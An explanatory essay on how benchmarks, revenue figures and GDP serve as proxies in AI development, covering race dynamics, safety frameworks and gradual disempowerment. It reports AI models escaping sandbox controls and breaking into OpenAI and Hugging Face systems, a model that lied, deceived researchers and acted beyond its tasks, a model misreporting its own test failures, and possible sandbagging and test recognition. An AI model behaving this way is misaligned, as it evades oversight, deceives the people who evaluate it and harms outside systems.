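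In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects the early part of the curve, since difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

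Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same imbalance in an earlier speed-up, which was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. This is a mild Goodhart effect, since the skills are real but a chart made of checkable tasks will overstate progress on everything else.

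In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this gap by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

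In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newest model improved by 17 points in a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

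The 17-point gap doesn't show that OpenAI gamed the index. The index has only 11 tasks, so changing one from a complete failure to a complete success raises the average by 9 points. A single index can also hide differences in what models are good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. GDPx, another test of professional work, gives a different order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. Buyers would learn more from giving the models a few tasks of their own than from either ranking.

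Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He compared benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark lengths from index scores, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. Still, a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Naam plausibly attributes it to benchmark designers favouring tasks a machine can mark, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. That choice of tasks would make forecasts based on benchmarks too optimistic even if no developer had tried to raise a score.

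Building better tests is getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the writing of the tasks. Meanwhile, developers will keep competing on the older, cheaper tests.

### Safety benchmarks as proxies

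Developers also use benchmarks to show that their models are safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether such benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave dozens of models a general capability score based on what their results on ordinary benchmarks had in common, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including a popular test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore raise these safety scores just by training a bigger model and present the rise as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

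A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more may say fewer false things, which benefits its users whatever the cause. But the score can't show that the developer's safety work achieved anything. Some of the measures Ren and colleagues examined did not improve with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. These measures are more informative about safety because a developer can't improve them just by making its model more capable.

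Later work raised the separate problem that a model may recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. A reward-seeking model could use this ability to pass an honesty test.

On tests for dangerous abilities, the pressure is instead to score low, because a low score makes a model easier to release. A model could also deliberately underperform. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI review of the model's reasoning partly to check for this, and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

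An outside evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR was not paid for the evaluation, so it avoided the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. But it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

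## Revenue, races between developers and safety commitments

A high benchmark score earns a developer nothing unless customers pay for the model, so investors also watch sales. They most often quote *annualised revenue*, which scales sales from a recent period, such as a month, up to a full year. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, investors treat this figure as the clearest signal of demand at OpenAI and Anthropic.

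### What annualised revenue measures

Suppose Alder's sales are $1 million in January and grow by $1 million every month, reaching $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $78 million, but its annualised revenue in December, which is that month's sales multiplied by 12, is $144 million. The higher figure may well be the better guide to next year, which is why people use it for young, fast-growing firms. But that depends on December being a normal month. If Alder persuades customers to buy $3 million of subscriptions in December instead of the following January, its annualised revenue rises to $180 million, even though it has sold nothing extra.

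The figure also depends on how a firm counts sales through partners. Many customers buy AI services from a cloud provider, which keeps a cut. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, the first method shows revenue of $100 and the second $80, although the developer ends up with $80 either way. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

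In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October they learned that it was about $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. Mills' sources said the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. Shares in AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

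On Mills' account, this change of method is a weak example of gaming a measure, because investors had asked for a comparable figure. But the $70 billion figure circulated without its explanation, and anyone who compared it with an older OpenAI figure would have mistaken the change of method for 40% growth. Share prices then fell although no customer had stopped paying, which suggests that investors rely heavily on this one number.

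The annual figure also depends on the period chosen. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year at that rate. So OpenAI's annual revenue that autumn could be given as $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion. None of these figures includes costs, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion.

Revenue is still a better proxy for useful help than Alder's weekly user count, because people rarely pay for long for something they don't want. But it leaves out harm to people who aren't customers, and it rewards haste. Suppose a new model would add $10 million a month to Alder's sales. Releasing it on 1 December instead of 1 January brings in only $10 million more this year, but adds $120 million to the annualised figure that Alder shows investors at the end of December. If the safety tests need another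 month, Alder's managers have to explain why that figure hasn't grown.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

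The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' *enmity*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Alder has a capability of 0.7, Birch has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.3. Birch can beat that only by lowering its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting Alder win gives Birch a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or 0.2 on average, so Birch has no reason to overtake. If Alder chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, Birch could overtake with a safety level just below 0.4, and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would expect from losing.

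So the most safety the leader can maintain and still win is its lead divided by the enmity. Here that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. With an enmity of 1, it would be 80%. Alder's precautions depend on how close Birch is, regardless of what Alder's managers think of the danger.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and so all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, becomes more likely to win by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it would have won 1/n of the time anyway and is now less safe when it does. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and the teams choose complete safety if this exceeds 1. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability c and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped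 at 1.

With μ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

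Disaster is more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know least about capabilities. The risk falls when skill matters more (a higher μ). With μ = 2, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 19% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and a 23% chance if each knows both, whereas at a lower μ the first case is the riskier one.

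Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and precautions always slow a team down. It leaves out customers, laws and second chances. Real developers release new models every few weeks or months and share the market, so losing one round matters much less to them. The model is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect.

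In the version of the paper's model where everyone's capability is known, a narrow lead makes the leader careless. Benchmarks provide some of that knowledge, because public leaderboards and indexes show every developer roughly how far ahead or behind it is. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about level on Epoch AI's index.

### What developers may do if a rival is less careful

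Several developers have published frameworks that commit them to certain precautions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

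The 2025 revision also added an exception allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI promised to make any such change cautiously and publicly. Critics replied that the company was already lowering its standards to release models faster.

Other developers have made similar allowances. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten the policy and dropped its promise not to train models unless it could ensure adequate safeguards in advance. In the new version, Anthropic promised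 a delay if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the race model, in which only a team that is ahead has room to be careful. Google DeepMind made a milder point in its framework of February 2025, that one developer's security measures are much less valuable if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

The case for such clauses is that a developer's restraint achieves little once another model poses the same danger. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected model, so a second one adds little risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger at each company. If six developers each run a 1% risk of this, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is nearly 6%, so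 a rival's carelessness is a poor reason for a developer to relax its own precautions. The clauses also mean that a single careless release could give every other developer a reason to lower its standards.

By late 2026 OpenAI's safety rules were changing again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers the requirements of California and EU law, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's own practices, including those that go beyond the law. A commitment that a law requires is presumably harder to relax when a rival misbehaves. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical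 level for cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

The breach in Constantin's title is the Hugging Face incident that Meinke cites as a sign of reward-seeking. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

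OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Constantin reported that the new monitoring took up about 20% of OpenAI's computing power. A rival that skipped the monitoring could have used that power for training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

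The pause was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, with stronger safeguards, and two more GPT-6 models later that month.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the tests, in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it.

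After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and this time it kept that promise. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

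In the race model, a developer with a narrow lead cuts its precautions almost to nothing, and OpenAI's lead was narrow at best. Its decisions are therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, but weaker evidence that a developer would accept a large commercial loss. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improved model. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, but there is no evidence that shelving the model was the reason. OpenAI also had to choose between a delay and a product that might have embarrassed it.

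### Do buyers reward safety?

A more hopeful argument is that if customers prefer safe products, a developer can gain business by being careful, and competition will push developers toward safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said something similar. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that shifting attention to safety would have a drawback, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

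The argument is strong for the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts is harmed directly if the agent lies or does things nobody asked for, and the company will often find out. In such cases, competition tends to improve what people get. OpenAI's decision may therefore have been good business, which would make rivals more likely to do the same.

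The argument is much weaker for harm to outsiders. Suppose Alder's assistant is slightly better at programming than Birch's but also helps criminals break into hospitals. Most of Alder's customers are not hospitals, so they get the better programming while others suffer the break-ins, much like the New York drivers who wanted their cars to pass the emissions test. Some customers may still leave out of conscience or because they fear bad publicity. A large enough scandal could also bring lawsuits and regulation that hurt Alder, but only after the harm had happened.

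Buyers also have trouble telling a safe model from one that only tests well. If customers reward a reputation for safety, firms will compete on that reputation, which improves safety only to the extent that the reputation matches how the models behave in use. Altman's remark is a forecast by someone with an interest in it, and it doesn't show that customers pay more for safer models or stop buying from less careful developers.

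### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Each developer could be more careful if it knew the others would be too. To escape the race, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on limits. Altman appears to want something similar. In August 2026 he told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. In September he hinted at a plan among several companies and said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

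Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because this usually leaves customers with higher prices or worse products. If Alder and Birch agree to hold back their next models for six months, their customers keep paying for the old ones, and both firms save the money they would have spent competing. The agreement looks the same from outside whether the firms want to finish safety tests or avoid the expense of competing. A firm that slows down by itself, as OpenAI did in August, doesn't have this problem. But it takes on some risk if it says publicly that it hopes its rivals will follow, since an agreement doesn't have to be written down.

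The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

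Opponents of an antitrust exemption are right that rivals could use talks about safety to fix prices or keep smaller firms out. But current law lets careful developers compete on speed while making it legally risky for them to discuss how to stop. Government rules would avoid much of this problem, since a firm that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its rivals.

OpenAI has since asked for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argued that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind. It proposed a series of capability thresholds, at each of which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. To help measure progress, it decided to publish how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time.

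In the race model, telling rivals how capable a team is can make the race more dangerous. But developers need a shared measure to check that others are keeping to a threshold, so sharing this information may be worth the risk if it is part of an agreement. If perplexity were the measure, it would become a target as well. A developer who wanted to avoid the next round of checks could try to make its models more capable without making them better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, which would make this harder.

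## Whether economic growth could stop serving people

Investors care about revenue mainly because they expect it to turn into profit, which is what a firm has left after paying its costs. Governments watch a broader number, gross domestic product (GDP), which is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Profit and GDP are both proxies for how well off people are. Firms usually make a profit by selling something buyers want for more than it cost to make, so both numbers tend to rise when people get more of what they want. But both leave out things such as pollution and unpaid care.

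Some researchers think economic growth could stop serving people if AI does most of the work. This concern raises two separate questions, whether extra income still improves people's lives and whether people would keep receiving the income that a growing economy produces.

### What extra income buys

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults about how they felt at particular moments. He also examined their life satisfaction. Both measures rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, however rich the person already was.

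BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports some of his later figures, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average life satisfaction was a little above 4 among people on low incomes, about 4.6 among those earning around $100,000 a year, and between 5.5 and 6 among people worth millions or billions. The first two figures suggest that a doubling goes with very roughly 0.25 points. On that assumption:

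| Starting income | Gain from doubling it | Extra money needed to double it | Gain from an extra $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.25 | $25,000 | 0.25 |
| $100,000 | 0.25 | $100,000 | 0.08 |
| $400,000 | 0.25 | $400,000 | 0.02 |

The same $25,000 goes with a gain about eleven times as large for the person at the top of the table as for the person at the bottom. If growth works like this, it never stops helping, but who gets the money matters a great deal. Growth also helps slowly, since even if everyone's income grows by 2% a year, incomes take 35 years to double.

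Researchers disagree about whether the gains flatten out in rich countries. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' daily mood stopped improving at an income of about $75,000, although their overall evaluation of their lives kept rising. Killingsworth found no such plateau. He, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data together and concluded that happiness keeps rising on average, but flattens above $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth of people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed the unhappy group's happiness to jump at exactly that income, which is hard to believe. The evidence for the rise in the average is therefore stronger than the evidence for the flattening.

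Comparisons between countries look less favourable to growth. In *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, Proto and Rustichini (2013) found that satisfaction clearly rose with GDP per person up to about $15,000 (in 2005 dollars) and then flattened. They also cite Richard Easterlin's finding that happiness and national income had no significant link over time.

One possible reason is that people care about their rank. *Inequality and Social Rank* (2020) found that extra income adds more to life satisfaction in more equal countries, as a theory based on rank predicts. If rank were all that mattered, doubling everybody's income would not raise life satisfaction, because nobody would move up. That is an extreme assumption, but even a partial effect would mean that the table above overstates the benefit of growth that reaches everyone.

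The figures may also overstate how much money affects happiness. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) point out that comparing richer and poorer people doesn't establish that income causes the difference, since cheerful or healthy people may earn more. The evidence on the very rich is also thin. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) relies on two samples of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and the other of 49.

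Extra income probably still helps people in rich countries, though each dollar helps them less than it helps the poor. But the studies of individuals measure the effects of money people receive, and the comparisons between countries come from economies that still depended on human workers. Neither can show what happens if GDP grows but most of the new income doesn't go to people.

### Christiano's slow failure

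In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how economic growth could stop serving people without any AI system rebelling. His premise is that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test many messages on a voter called Bob and learn which ones make him more likely to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the result would take years to appear and nobody has a score for it.

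The next premise is that machine learning widens this gap, because it can try vastly more strategies than people can. It would become much easier to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live well. (Life satisfaction surveys are proxies too. They are fairly trustworthy today partly because few people gain anything by raising them.)

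People have often noticed when a new method of optimisation gave silly answers, which offers some reassurance. George Dantzig, who invented a fast method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s, later had a computer plan his diet, and the plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He made a few more attempts, then went back to common sense. Institutions have corrected bad measures too. Britain gave up its target for broad money, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

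These are real corrections, but the mistakes were fairly easy to see, and Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar. Christiano's third premise is that correction will fall behind. He expects people to manage at first by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complicated, he expects fixing them to become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People will then need trial and error to find the fixes, and that process will also aim at something measurable.

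Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, described an AI system that is told to reduce crime and lengthens the crime report form so that fewer people fill it in. Officials soon notice and forbid this, and the system tries something else. Hobson found this fairly comforting, since officials would have to patch the system many times before it came up with a trick they couldn't detect. But each patch removes only a trick that someone noticed, so repeated patching also selects for tricks that go undetected.

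Christiano argues that competition makes it hard to stop pursuing growth, because a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Firms that once made money by serving customers would eventually make most of it by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. People would really be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. By the time they agreed, they might no longer be able to change course.

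This last step can happen only if customers can't tell that a firm is cheating them, or have no better firm to turn to. That is plausible for financial or medical advice but less so for groceries. Christiano gives no timescale for this step, and he wrote in the comments that he thought people would most likely solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe.

Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the race model, replied that Christiano's halfway state would not last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, things would get much worse very quickly.

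Shulman's reply is a serious problem for the idea of a long, comfortable decline. An honest AI adviser could have told Dantzig, or the officials in Hobson's example, what was wrong with the measure. Such advice helps less if people can't tell a real repair from one that only looks good, or if they understand the problem but can't act on it. The managers of Alder and Birch already know that reminders help nobody. Better advice wouldn't get either firm to give them up alone, though it might help the firms design an agreement that both could check.

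### Firms that trade mainly with one another

Competition plays an even larger role in the story Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Several companies sell software that advises managers. Firms that let the software make decisions do better, and the rest copy them or fall behind. The most automated firms can negotiate fastest with one another, so firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.

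At first, almost everyone benefits from this. Goods are cheap, workers who lose their jobs get generous payoffs, and nobody can persuade a court that consumers are being harmed. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and their GDP booms, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall far behind. Later, the firms no longer need people's goodwill. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines can do without.

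Critch tells different versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and banks either get left behind or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more is still there. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, making one firm behave better would change little, because its rivals would take over its role. He would rather reduce the pressure and find ways for firms to cooperate.

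The story doesn't explain why firms would stop paying their owners. Competition may force firms to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. Suppose Alder and Birch start with equal capital and each earn 20% a year on it. Alder reinvests everything, while Birch pays a tenth of its profits to its owners and so grows by 18% a year. After 30 years, Alder is 237 times its original size and Birch 143 times. Birch's share of their combined capital has fallen from 50% to 38%, but its yearly payments to its owners have also grown to 143 times their original size. Selection favours the firm that pays people nothing, but so slowly that people could become very rich in the meantime.

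One possible answer is that owners would lose control of the payments. Alder's board might at first meet its automated chief executive every week. If meetings slow the firm down and Birch's board has stopped holding them, Alder's board may decide to meet once a year and then hardly at all. As in the other races between firms, each board would prefer everyone to slow down. This is plausible, but a board that seldom meets still has the legal right to dismiss its chief executive. For owners to lose control, that right would have to become worthless in every major country, and Critch mostly assumes this by supposing that governments fail to keep up. The loss of oxygen is the least supported part of the story, because it requires governments and owners to fail even after the danger is obvious.

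### Why the economy has needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy has served people as well as it has mainly because it could not run without them. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and regulation, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has mattered more.

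If AI replaces human labour, households stop earning wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want. This can happen even if every AI system does as it is told. Competition encourages this replacement because firms that keep people in charge of every decision will be slower than rivals that don't. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for each worker but have few such duties for software. And people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

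Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. GDP could rise in both. In this invented example, the amounts are adjusted for average inflation and the population stays the same:

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
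|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending by or for people | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| All other spending | 20 | 840 | 900 |
| People's share of GDP | 80% | 16% | 10% |
| Price of necessities, compared with average prices | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Necessities that people's spending could buy | 80 | 160 | 25 |

In the second column, people can buy twice as much as today. In the third, they spend 25% more than today, but AI firms have outbid them for land and energy, so food and housing cost four times as much and people can buy less than a third of today's amount. GDP alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it grows tenfold in both.

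The "other spending" is mostly investment. Today, firms build factories largely to make things that people will buy later. In the other two columns, they build data centres and power plants mainly to run AI systems that design more data centres and power plants. GDP counts new buildings and machines, so firms that trade mainly with one another can raise GDP for as long as they keep expanding. It doesn't separately count the electricity that one firm sells another for use in production, since that would count the same output twice.

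Someone who cares only about living standards might accept relative disempowerment. On the rough figures above, doubling people's income would add about 0.25 points to their life satisfaction. Kulveit and colleagues still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer decide how most of its resources were used. People with 16% of the spending also couldn't easily outbid other buyers if land or energy became scarce, so the outcome in the second column could turn into the one in the third.

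### Keeping demand human

Wages are only one way for people to get money, so labour's share of GDP could fall to zero without making anyone poorer. People could own the AI firms through pension funds or a public investment fund, or vote to tax the firms' profits. If AI firms in the second column made profits of 500, a 40% tax would raise 200, which is two and a half times what people spend today. With that income, households would still decide much of what the economy makes.

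Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes need those citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If the taxes came from AI firms instead, that need would disappear, and citizens would depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get much of their money from oil and are often unresponsive to their citizens. Automation could also remove another limit on governments, which is that soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

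Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives matters a lot. Norway is only partly reassuring, though, because its government still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

Ownership has a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and lost power to entrepreneurs who owned newer, faster-growing assets. Owning a small part of every firm, including new ones, would avoid much of this. It wouldn't help people who own nothing, or anyone if governments stopped protecting property.

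The economy, culture and the state can also weaken one another. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to influence public attitudes and the law. AI firms that wanted fewer limits on automation could do the same with much more money. But voters who fear for their jobs can influence politics too, and they are a large group with a strong reason to organise while they still have some leverage. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Introducing taxes and shared ownership early would be a sensible start, since it would keep households spending while people still had the votes to work out the rest of a plan.

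### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society at a pace set by human and organisational change. AI may speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. Delays like this give courts, regulators and voters time to notice a bad measure and replace it. Christiano thought the slow stage of his scenario might be brief because AI would be improving so quickly, but slow adoption would lengthen that stage.

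This is a good argument against the faster versions of these stories. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which depends more on the direction of change than on its speed. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every delay. They would like to make drug testing faster, and they think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. But some delays exist because a person has to approve something. Dropping a redundant form is harmless, but replacing the people who review a drug trial also removes someone who could have said no.

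### The post-growth argument and the case for growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the economy is already misaligned because it pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment, and that AI systems built to succeed in it are therefore unlikely to serve people well. They draw on *post-growth* economics, whose proponents argue that rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal for three reasons: growth is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

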